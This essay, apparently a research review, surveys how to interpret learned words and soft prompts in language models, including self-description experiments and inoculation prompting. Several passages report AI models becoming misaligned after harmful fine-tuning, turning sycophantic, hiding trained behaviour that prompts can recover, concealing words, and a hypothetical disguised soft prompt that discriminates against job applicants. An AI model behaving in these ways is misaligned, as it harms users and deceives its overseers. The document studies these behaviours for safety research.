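The experiment shows that misleading soft prompts exist and are easy to find, but not that ordinary training produces them. Someone could still exploit such prompts. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers the harmless-looking words nearest to it, while the prompt discriminates against a minority.

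The disguise was also not always complete. In the examples Khashabi and colleagues print for the five-grade task, the word that didn't fit was often "terrible", which is one of the grades, and the soft prompts containing it were slightly more accurate. Short prompts were also harder to disguise, and the match dropped below 60% with only four vectors. A learned word has one vector, so it may be harder still to disguise. However, the results improved with model size, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

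### Reading the activity inside the model

Researchers can also read a soft prompt after the model has begun to process it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) did this in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* with InSPEcT, a version of Patchscopes. They inserted the model's activity on a soft prompt into a second prompt, after a few descriptions of other tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. The model often continued with a description of the soft prompt's task. Unlike a list of neighbours, this method treats the vectors as a group and can produce a description of any length.

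Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for two Llama models and saved them at several points during training. They scored the models' descriptions of these soft prompts by how many of the task's labels they mentioned and how much they overlapped with reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label. For one soft prompt trained on film reviews, the model wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

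Soft prompts that were more accurate at their task generally produced better descriptions, and so did longer ones. The link with accuracy is partly unsurprising, because a soft prompt saved early in training contains little information about its task. On Llama 3, the descriptions got slightly worse at the highest accuracies, mainly for the shortest soft prompts. The researchers left out the task about types of answer, on which both accuracy and readability were low.

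InSPEcT could sometimes reveal more than the name of the task. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. They asked the model which features it used for each label. Descriptions that mentioned one of these words tended to come from soft prompts that made the model give the associated answer too often. This is a correlation across many descriptions, so any single description may still be wrong. The researchers also didn't edit a description and turn it back into vectors to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

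### Training a translator

InSPEcT depends heavily on which layer supplies the activity and which layer receives it. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most of the 1,024 possible pairs in a 32-layer model produce nonsense. Even with the best pair they found, InSPEcT failed completely on their own collection of classification tasks. Given a soft prompt for telling musical instruments apart, it produced a description of deciding between Shakespeare and Marlowe. Ramati and colleagues had written that description as an example for the second prompt, so the model had apparently copied it instead of reading the vectors.

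Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator instead. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of tasks that already had written instructions, then fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to produce the instructions from the vectors. To test the translator on new tasks, they used its descriptions as ordinary prompts and measured how much the resulting answers overlapped with the correct ones. For each task, they generated ten descriptions and kept the one that worked best on the training examples.

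The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on this measure. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or 32% as much, and InSPEcT's reached 13%. About 84% of the translator's descriptions and 47% of InSPEcT's did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The translator's descriptions also worked with GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company, which suggests that they conveyed their information in ordinary English.

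The 32% figure understates how well the translator works, because the tasks' original instructions did only a little better. Most of the gap is therefore between trained vectors and any of these written prompts. One possible reason is that soft prompts affect the model differently. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) reports that written instructions and examples produce a change in the middle layers that soft prompts don't. Soft prompts also learn from hundreds of examples, which can teach details of format and wording that an instruction leaves out.

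Reading soft prompts has clearly improved since 2021, but the translator's mistakes are harder to spot than gibberish because they are fluent. For the task of sorting film reviews into five grades, one version of the translator described sorting text into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. For a task about whether one event could cause another, it got both labels right but wrongly added that the explanations concerned plot holes.

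Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator only on descriptions of what a task is, so it cannot explain how a soft prompt solves the task. It also works for only one model. Training it requires vectors whose meaning people can already write down, which is a problem for machine concepts. Given a vector for something unfamiliar, the translator may well produce the closest familiar description.

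Another option is to train for readability. Patel and colleagues used an existing method that builds prompts from real tokens, so the prompts can be read directly. For sorting film reviews with a small version of GPT-2, the method produced "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. When they also rewarded text to which another model assigned a high probability, it produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which gave 71%. When they rewarded only likely text, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The prompts consisted of ordinary words, but none of them described the task.

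### When the neighbours match the meaning

Some trained vectors do have neighbours that match their meaning. Radevski and colleagues listed the nearest vocabulary items for the steering tokens they trained on Qwen3-8B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The nearest word to the token for answering in French was "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. The tokens for length were closest to digits from the limits they stood for, such as "50" and "70". The trained "and" token had no meaningful neighbours, and its highest cosine similarities were only about 0.09 to 0.10.

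Both models use embeddings of 4,096 numbers. If 150,000 words had random embeddings of this size, the closest one to a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 with it. Real embeddings are not random, but this comparison suggests that a cosine of 0.10 means very little and a cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance.

However, the match with "French" may have been there before training, because each behaviour token started as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. If an instruction has four tokens with embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, the average has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, which is close to what the researchers measured after training. The neighbours show that training did not move the token away from "French", but not that training would have moved it there from a different starting point.

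It is also unsurprising that the trained "and" is isolated, since it started at zero and had an extra term in its loss. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, a version that started as a copy of the ordinary word "and" worked about as well on new pairs of behaviours (70.8% accuracy compared with 69.1%). That version's neighbours might have looked much more sensible, even though it did the same job.

A match is better evidence when the vector did not start near the matching words. Lester and colleagues found a task's labels among the neighbours of soft prompts that had started from random numbers or common words. The starting point cannot easily explain this, so training must have moved the vectors towards the labels. The new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained could be tested the same way, because they started as copies of unrelated words. If the vector for short answers had moved from "accurate"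 towards "brief", its neighbours would be some evidence of what it had learned.

Even then, the neighbouring words are only a clue to the vector's meaning. To test it, researchers can put those words into a request in place of the vector and see whether the model behaves the same way. A vector can also work without good neighbours, as the trained "and" did. The method is most limited for machine concepts that have no name, because the vocabulary may not contain a word that should be near the correct vector.

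## Can a model say what its new word means?

A learned word can be used in a question as well as in a request, so researchers can ask a model for synonyms of the word or for a description of the answers it should produce. Hewitt and colleagues use the term self-verbalization for the model's own description, in ordinary language, of what the word means. Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, this description comes from running the whole model on the trained vector. The model receives only that vector, so a label such as "~singlesentence" cannot reveal the concept to it.

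A model asked what its new word means will usually respond, whether or not its answer is accurate, so Hewitt and colleagues check the answers with plug-in evaluation. They replace the learned word in a request with the model's description and measure how far the new answers move towards the training examples. If Gemma gives "brief" as a synonym for "~short", for example, they ask for "a brief answer" and count the words.

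### The word "lack"

The idea grew out of an informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to list ten synonyms for a word they had trained for single-sentence answers. Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a made-up pronunciation, and listed "no", "absence", "void" and "lack", among others. Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the researchers had wanted something like "short" or "concise", and at first thought this was a negative result.

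They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the share of the gap that "lack" closed was

(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = −27.1 / −41.7 = 65%.

The word "lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning an ordinary word that affects a model much as a learned word does, though people see the two words as unrelated.

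The number of sentences doesn't fully capture the effect. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma wrote, "Okay. Here's a recipe for tiramisu: Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." That is six sentences, most of them one word long. According to Hewitt, Gemma writes in this clipped tone when given the learned word, but not when asked in plain English for a single-sentence answer. So "lack" may describe one aspect of the learned word better than the researchers' own label does.

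However, "lack" may not be so foreign to people. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, but someone guessing at its meaning might decide that the answer should lack something and keep it sparse. According to an online summary of the ICLR paper, Hewitt and colleagues saw GPT-5's answers fall from 29 sentences to 5.5, and GPT-5 occasionally mentioned "laconic". They had noted in the preprint that "lack" shares no word pieces with "laconic", but a model that has processed many typing errors could still connect the two by reading "lack" as a misspelling.

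Other odd words may shorten Gemma's answers. In a later test, Gemma offered "text" as a synonym for a new word for single-sentence answers. "Text" has no more to do with brevity than "lack" does, but it reduced the average answer to 17.7 sentences. "Record", from the same list, left the average at 42.8. Hewitt and colleagues did not test randomly chosen words, so it is unclear how unusual the effect of "lack" is.

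### The questionnaire

To test this systematically, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with four basic questions. They asked Gemma for five synonyms of the learned word, a description of the answers it refers to, the sentiment with which Gemma would respond, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Each question came in three versions, one plain and two with a reason added, such as "I am trying to understand your behavior", for a total of twelve prompts.

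Each prompt ended with the request used in training, for example "Give me a ~short answer", to make sure the word had its usual effect. The researchers also wrote the opening words of each reply, such as "Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms". These openings made it harder for Gemma to decline, but they also left it little opportunity to answer "I don't know".

They then asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the learned word. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed both sets of replies into one instruction, usually a paragraph long. This instruction replaced the learned word in plug-in evaluation. The researchers tested each synonym separately.

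The table shows what share of the gap each kind of description closed, along with the word whose embedding was copied to start the training. "Best synonym" is the most effective synonym Gemma offered, which is not always among the four shown.

| Concept | Starting word | Synonyms from Gemma | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | −1% | 24% | 39% |
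| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 23% | 44% | 76% |
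| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 13% | 24% | 127% |

On average, the learned words closed 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83%, the best synonyms 39% and the first synonyms 25%. The average for first synonyms depends heavily on "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers. Without it, the average is 15%.

The long descriptions contain useful information. Gemma correctly described the single-sentence word as standing for self-contained answers "expressed in exactly one sentence", although its training included no description of the word. The other results are harder to interpret.

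### Traces of the starting word

Many of the synonyms fit the starting word better than the concept. Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word, including "alone", are all close to "single", and those for short answers include "accurate" itself. For refusals, Gemma began with "ineffective" and "unproductive", but then gave "element", "component", "part" and "unit", which are closer to "single". The synonyms therefore seem to partly reflect the starting word, though this is an inference from Hewitt and colleagues' tables and they do not draw it.

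The scores add to the suspicion that the synonyms could produce some of the right behaviour because of how Gemma already responds to such words, even if it had learned nothing it could describe. The best synonym for the "like" word, "single", scored 5%. For short answers, asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap without any training, and the first synonym, "exact", closed only slightly more, at 36%.

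The descriptions show similar traces. Gemma explained the "like" word as calling for a single, focused thought, and in one reply it called its own single-sentence example an "accurate" answer. The experiment by Park and colleagues, who started their Mistral word for short answers from "general", may contain another case. Mistral gave sensible synonyms such as "brief" and "succinct", but it twice added that they were similar in meaning to "average", and once to "middling".

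The starting word cannot explain all of Gemma's synonyms. The word for long answers also began as "accurate", but Gemma's synonyms for it were "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous". Oddly, this learned word had the weakest control over Gemma's answers, while the "like" word controlled them very well but had some of the least informative synonyms. "Unmatched" and "unrivaled" could be a compromise between "single" and praise, but "small" and "tiny" don't obviously come from either "single" or wrong answers.

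Gemma's descriptions of the vectors may even be accurate. Training only has to change a vector enough to produce the desired answers, so much of the original meaning could remain. "Solitary" would then accurately describe part of the vector, but the researchers would learn from it only which word they had started from.

### What the summarising model could see

In its long descriptions, Gemma often displayed the behaviour it was discussing, because every question included the trained request. Gemini could therefore work out the concept from the style of the replies, even if their content was wrong.

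This is easiest to see with the "like" word. None of Gemma's twelve replies explained that the word called for frequent use of "like", but many were full of it. Gemini's instruction specified "informal fillers" such as "like" and "you know?", but also a "solitary" tone and "single, isolated thoughts", so it seems to combine the style of the replies with the starting word. Hewitt and colleagues themselves suggest that Gemini may have picked up on the style here.

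Something similar probably happened with flattery. When asked to describe flattering answers, Gemma called them robotic and overly formal once, and clever and playful twice. None of these descriptions mentioned praise, although Gemma kept complimenting the researchers as it wrote them. Its answer to a question about sentiment came closer, with the phrase "playful admiration". Gemini's instruction to begin with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence or curiosity closed 100% of the gap.

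A summarising model also decides which replies to ignore. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral for an instruction that would make it behave as it did with the word for short answers, it twice suggested taking a deep breath and focusing on the present moment. Claude Opus 4.5 left this out of its summary, which asked for brief, direct answers. This was sensible, but the resulting description depends a good deal on Claude's judgement about which replies made sense.

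Hewitt and colleagues say that some of their questions did not produce useful descriptions for every word, and they used the summaries to measure the total useful information across the replies. The 83% average is a reasonable measure of that total, but it does not show how well Gemma can explain a word on its own, because a stronger model compared Gemma's replies with and without the word and wrote the final instruction.

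### Does a working description give the meaning?

Even a description that came entirely from Gemma could pass plug-in evaluation without giving the word's meaning. The test shows only that the description is enough to produce the measured behaviour, and descriptions with different meanings can produce the same behaviour. For example, "use fewer than 50 words" and "answer as if sending a telegram" would both make answers shorter.

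The instruction used to generate the training answers for the wrong-answer word asked for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini used Gemma's replies to write an instruction to answer with a single random word or a random string of characters, without coherent explanations. The resulting answers averaged 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.8 for the learned word and 7.6 for the training answers. Gemini's instruction closed 127% of the gap, but a random word such as "banana" is a different kind of wrong answer from a plausible falsehood.

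The test can also give a low score to a good description. To a person, "detailed" is a reasonable synonym for a word that produces long answers. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for a "detailed" answer, its answers averaged 733 words, slightly fewer than its default 778. Gemma's default answers may already be about as detailed as the ones it gives on request. "Lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. These low scores reflect how Gemma responds to English adjectives, and don't show that it misunderstood the learned word.

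A stricter test would compare the answers themselves. Suppose that *w* is the learned word, *d* is the description and *x* is a question. Researchers could generate answers *y* with the learned word and calculate the average of

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *d*).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if each answer has the same probability under the word as under the description. For example, the only two possible answers, A and B, might both score 8 for wrongness. If the learned word produces each half the time, while the description produces A 90% of the time, both get the same score in plug-in evaluation. The divergence, however, is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

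Even a value of zero would apply only to the requests in the test. The description might still fail when a request is negated, or when someone asks the model whether a text is an example of the concept.

### Invented words and hidden vocabularies

Sometimes a model answers with a word that doesn't exist. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about "~kidmode", it produced "poornessily" and "mutexpoitary". Both consist of several tokens, so neither was already a single item in Mistral's vocabulary. Mistral defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues consider two explanations for the word: it may be a failed attempt at writing "~kidmode", or it may combine "poor", in the sense of unadorned, with an adverbial ending. Mistral also described "~kidmode" in plain English as answers that are easy for children to understand, so it could express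 the concept without an invented word.

A similar claim about an image generator attracted much more attention. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles included the gibberish "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When the researchers used this phrase as a prompt, they got pictures of birds. They proposed that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary in which such strings had meanings. Their procedure was very close to the "lack" experiment, which also used a model's unexpected output as input.

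Critics questioned whether these strings behaved like words. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who tried some of them in longer prompts, found the results inconsistent and thought much of the effect could be chance. Others noticed that "Apoploe" joins the beginnings of *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the scientific names of two bird families. Raphaël Millière showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) that people can deliberately build nonsense words that work, by joining pieces of real words from several languages or imitating the style of scientific names.

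On this explanation, the string produces birds because it resembles real bird names, and there is no separate vocabulary. The case of "lack" is different because it is an ordinary word and affected at least two language models. But its effect could also come from familiar associations, including "lacking" and "laconic", rather than from a concept that only machines share.

### Other evidence on self-description

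There is better evidence that models can sometimes describe what training has taught them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as taking risky bets, but did not describe it. When the models were asked about themselves, they became more likely to use words like "risky". Hewitt and colleagues point out that these results were mostly structured answers, or probabilities of words chosen in advance, whereas Gemma could answer freely about a learned word.

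Free text can contain much more information than a structured answer. But a model that has to reply with one word or a number has little opportunity to display the behaviour, so the behaviour is hard to guess from the style of the answer. The experiments also differ because Betley and colleagues trained the model itself, and a model might describe its altered tendencies without being able to interpret a new vector at its input.

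Another approach is to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added vectors for known concepts to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. He counted only cases in which the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. This addresses the problem of style, but even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been added.

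A model's self-reports are most valuable if they contain something an outsider couldn't have worked out. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested for this by asking models which sentences were more acceptable and comparing the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. The study covered only grammar and word prediction, so it doesn't rule out self-knowledge about learned words, but it shows that a report can be correct without coming from privileged access to the model's own workings.

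The same doubt applies to methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, such as activation oracles. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether the model writing the description needs that activity or can answer from the text the first model was processing. On some tasks, access to the activity did not seem to help.

Trained translators can still reveal information that a model's own answers would leave out. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used such translators to recover words that other models had been fine-tuned to conceal. Self-verbalization would be of limited use in such a case, because a model that is able to answer may have been trained not to.

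### Controls for the learned words

The most useful first control would be to give the same questionnaire to an untrained copy of the starting word. If an untrained copy of "single" also yields "solitary" and "lone", training did not produce those synonyms. Researchers could also train the same concept several times from different starting words, since synonyms that appear every time are much more likely to come from the examples. Africa and Holmes already use an untrained copy and a vector with a random direction as comparison tokens, though for a different purpose, and both would be easy to add here.

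To control for the style of the replies, researchers could leave out the request that triggers the behaviour, as they did in the original "lack" question, or have another model rewrite Gemma's replies in neutral prose before Gemini reads them. They could also give Gemini ordinary answers produced with the learned word instead of self-descriptions. If Gemini wrote an equally good instruction from those, the self-descriptions would have added nothing beyond what Gemini could infer from the behaviour.

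Multiple-choice questions would avoid the need for a summarising model. Gemma could choose each learned word's meaning from the seven concepts in the experiment, and guessing would be right one time in seven. The options would need to be in random order, and the untrained copies would show whether "single" already made Gemma favour "single sentence". This would test whether Gemma can recognise the right description, which is easier than producing one.

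The claim about machine-only synonyms needs two more comparisons. The first would try many random words in the sentence "Give me a … answer" to show how much an arbitrary word changes the result. The second would ask people to guess what a "lack" answer or an "unrivaled" answer should look like. Some might well write a very short answer for "lack" and a flattering one for "unrivaled", and then the synonyms would not be machine-only.

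## Does a learned word reach anything that ordinary words cannot?

Typing "lack" shortened Gemma's answers, but much less than the learned word for single-sentence answers did. If a longer text could produce the full effect, the learned word would only be an abbreviation. If no text could, the word would let people ask for something they couldn't ask for before, which would support Hewitt's claim that human languages are inadequate for discussing machine concepts.

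A typed prompt could match a learned word by producing the same behaviour or by producing the same activity in the model's layers. Matching the behaviour is easier, because different patterns of activity can lead to the same answers.

### Counting what one vector can select

A typed token has to be one of the *V* items in the model's vocabulary, while a trained embedding can be any list of numbers of the right length. If a model always picks the most probable next token, one typed token can lead to at most *V* different texts. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that one could build a Transformer in which choosing a single vector is enough to produce any of the *V*ᴺ possible texts of *N* tokens.

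They proved a similar result for replies to a user. If the vocabulary has three tokens, numbered 1 to 3, and the user and the model each write one token, there are 3³ = 27 possible rules for matching replies to inputs. An ordinary token placed before the user's can select at most three of these rules, but a vector placed there can contain the whole rule. For the rule that answers 1 with 3, 2 with 1, and 3 with 2, the vector is (3/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the specially built Transformer looks up the entry that matches the user's token.

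Varying a single input vector can also get more texts out of an ordinary model than trying every token, even though the model doesn't use its inputs as a lookup table. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single input vector instead, it produced 46,812 different texts of ten tokens, and they had not tried to find them all.

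However, this compares one vector with one token, and users can type several. With LLaMA-7B, two typed tokens already allow about a billion prompts. The result shows that a learned word can fit more into one position than a typed token can, but a longer text might still have the same effect.

### What neither text nor vectors can change

Petrov and colleagues also found a limit that applies to both learned and typed words. When a model computes an attention average, a new token takes a share of the weight and reduces all the other weights by the same proportion. Suppose "tomato", "salad" and "fork" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a new word takes half the total, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so "tomato" still gets twice as much as "salad". Fine-tuning can change these ratios because it changes the parameters that determine them.

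The proof covers prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the text at every layer instead of only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks this method above trained embeddings in expressive power, and trained embeddings above typed prompts. Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to a learned word or a typed prompt in the same position.

To see whether the limit matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny Transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix never did. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse this. The team also trained a model on four tasks at once without telling it which one to do, and a prefix could then select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix,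 a larger model could also combine two tasks it knew, sorting digits and adding 1 to each, with 93% accuracy. But when the task required a new skill, counting how often each digit occurred, the model with a prefix was only 1% accurate.

These were toy models, and the strict limit holds only within a layer. A prefix can change one layer's output and so influence what the next layer attends to, although less freely than fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that fixed attention ratios explain why prefix-tuning often performs badly, and notes that a short prefix has little weight when the input is long. The vector's position may also matter. In "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", the learned word comes after the question, so the activity at that word can already include information from the question. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether a vector placed after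 the text is more powerful than one placed before it.

The limit isn't much of a drawback for machine concepts. If the model already represents and uses a concept, a word for it only has to select that concept and doesn't need to teach the model a new skill.

### Trying every typed prompt

A real model's vocabulary is too large for anyone to try every typed prompt of even moderate length. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best typed prompt within a length limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even if a learned word has an exact equivalent in English, researchers might never find it, whereas they can train a vector in small steps.

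Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoided this problem by using a vocabulary of two tokens, one for each side of a coin. They trained small models to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for six inputs that would prepare a model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Only 64 sequences of six ordinary tokens were possible, so they tried them all. Six trained vectors worked better than the best of these sequences and made the model's predictions about as good as possible.

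The reason is partly arithmetic. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal prediction after *k* heads in *n* flips is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

One head in six flips gives a prediction of 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, so no typed sequence of six flips gives 0.2. With 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction would be 201/1,002, or almost exactly 0.2. In theory, then, a long enough typed sequence could match the vectors, but the vectors needed only six positions here.

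The trained vectors also had limits. Genewein and colleagues tried to prepare a model to predict flips of a coin that could be either of two, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Neither typed inputs nor trained vectors produced the best possible predictions. Using 25 vectors did not help, but fine-tuning the model did.

Yu and colleagues found that typed prompts also have limits. For some sets of questions, no Transformer can accurately produce every possible set of answers from typed prompts of reasonable length. Short prompts also lose their influence over the later parts of a very long answer. Other researchers have proved that trained vectors can make a Transformer memorise any finite set of examples, but Yu and colleagues warn that those proofs use different assumptions, so the results aren't directly comparable. All of these results concern the hardest possible tasks,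 and an everyday concept such as flattery may be nowhere near these limits.

### Exact and approximate matches

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost certainly no typed prompt can produce exactly the same internal state as a steering vector. Typed prompts produce a countable set of separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector nearly always gives a state that is not one of them. Even if someone chose a vector to hit one of the points at one token, the steered state would differ from the typed one at the next. In tests on three open models, the researchers found no typed prompt that matched a steered state.

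The proof is about steering, but similar reasoning should apply to learned words, because training will almost never produce a vector identical to an existing embedding.

But an exact match is too strict a test of whether people need a new word. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof that any two different prompts almost certainly produce different states. "Be brief" and "Be concise" therefore produce different states, and by this standard every English sentence would reach something that no other sentence can. More useful questions are how far a learned word takes a model from the states that typed text produces, and whether the difference affects the model's answers. The proof doesn't give a minimum distance between states.

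### Inoculation with a word nobody can type

The best measurement of this distance comes from research on safety training. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it misaligned in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting reduces this by starting each harmful example with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice". The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and shows it much less when the instruction is absent. Anthropic has used the technique in training some of its Claude models. But any user who types the instruction can bring the behaviour back.

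Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a learned word. They kept the model frozen and used their six kinds of training exercise to train a token to stand for the bad behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. Each harmful example had the token as its entire system prompt (the text that precedes a user's message), and about half of the examples were clean answers under other prompts. Before deployment they removed the token's vectors so that no user could enter it.

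The tests used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. When Qwen learned reckless sports advice under an English label, 32% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if a user typed that label or a close variant. With the learned word as the label, the figure was 0.1%. Without any label, both versions gave about the same amount of reckless sports advice.

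Most of this drop did not depend on what the token meant. Africa and Holmes also used an untrained copy of the word "thing" as the label, which reduced the figure to 0.7%. But typing "thing" then brought back the reckless advice almost as strongly as the copied token did. When they used a token with a random vector instead, a single typed letter partly brought the behaviour back on Qwen. Neither input brought it back when the label was the trained token.

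On the sports and finance tasks, the models were hardly more dangerous than the original models when both were given a wider range of typed prompts. Automated searches for more effective prompts recovered some of the behaviour on Gemma and OLMo. The behaviour also returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back, so the models had kept it in a hidden form.

The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. When tested without any label, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27% of the time after inoculation with a learned word, compared with 18% after inoculation with an English label. It had learned to be sycophantic whether or not the token was present. On harassment, the English label was a command to be mean, and models inoculated with a learned word followed it more strongly than those inoculated in English.

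A token can also acquire its meaning while the whole model is trained. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) introduced a "quarantine" token during midtraining, the stage just before a model learns to act as an assistant. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly in quarantine mode and normally otherwise. They later fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode.

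They also tested a 120-billion-parameter model without the token. Midtraining on a mixture of bad behaviours reduced its average misalignment rate from 0.41 to 0.17 on six tests unlike the fine-tuning data. The model also kept harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misalignment on these tests about as much, did better on risky advice itself, and preserved the harmless features better. The benefits of midtraining did not reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

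The quarantine was also incomplete, because prompts that resembled the training instructions increased misalignment even without the token. The English words around the token may be the cause. Africa and Holmes found that when they used an English sentence containing their token as the label, the model partly associated the fine-tuned behaviour with the rest of the sentence. They suggest that the midtrained token did less well because the model wasn't fine-tuned under it, but O'Brien and colleagues did include that token in the system prompts during fine-tuning.

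*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes another variant, token inoculation, for knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses. According to Africa and Holmes, the method's marker token also gets its meaning from training the whole model.

### Distance from typed text

Africa and Holmes tested whether typed text could put a model in the same state as the token does. They recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, averaged over the middle third of the layers and over eight sports questions. They did this for the token, for no system prompt, and for about 1,040 typed system prompts. About 1,000 of the typed prompts were random single tokens. The rest included the English label, descriptions of the behaviour, and synonyms the model had given for the token.

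They calculated two numbers. The first, isolation, is

distance from the token's state to the nearest typed state / typical distance between neighbouring typed states.

If typed states are usually 2 units from their nearest neighbour and the token's state is 16 units from the nearest typed state, its isolation is 8. The other number, extent, measures how far typed text can move the model in the token's direction. 0% means no movement from the state without a system prompt, and 100% means as far as the token moves it. Africa and Holmes took the highest value among the typed prompts. They left out the two directions in which typed states vary most, so that extent measures movement towards what is distinctive about the token.

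In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any point looks somewhat separate from the others, so the researchers repeated the calculation with each typed prompt in the token's place to see how isolated an ordinary prompt would be. The table shows the results for the sports task.

| Measure | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of trained token, frozen model | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
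| Isolation of trained token, after fine-tuning | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Isolation of untrained copy of "thing", after fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Isolation that 95% of typed prompts stay below, after fine-tuning | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Extent of typed text towards trained token, after fine-tuning | 31% | 77% | 47% |
| Extent of typed text towards untrained copy, after fine-tuning | 83% | 128% | 110% |

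After fine-tuning, the trained token put all three models in a state far from any that typed prompts produced, and no typed prompt moved them as far in the token's direction. Repeat runs and the finance task gave similar results. The untrained copy stayed among the states from typed prompts, and the token with a random vector was near the edge of them.

The results were quite different before fine-tuning, when the trained token was added to the frozen model. The extent of typed text ranged from 104% to 138%, so at least one typed prompt moved each model further in the token's direction than the token did. The prompt could still have produced a different state, because two states can match in one direction and differ in many others. The token's state was already fairly isolated on Qwen, but on Gemma and OLMo it was about as close to a typed state as typed states are to each other.

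The separation therefore came mostly from fine-tuning under the token. This probably happened because the harmful examples taught the model to treat the token as a signal for reckless answers, while the clean examples taught it to answer normally under other prompts. Training the word first still mattered, since untrained tokens became far less isolated after the same fine-tuning.

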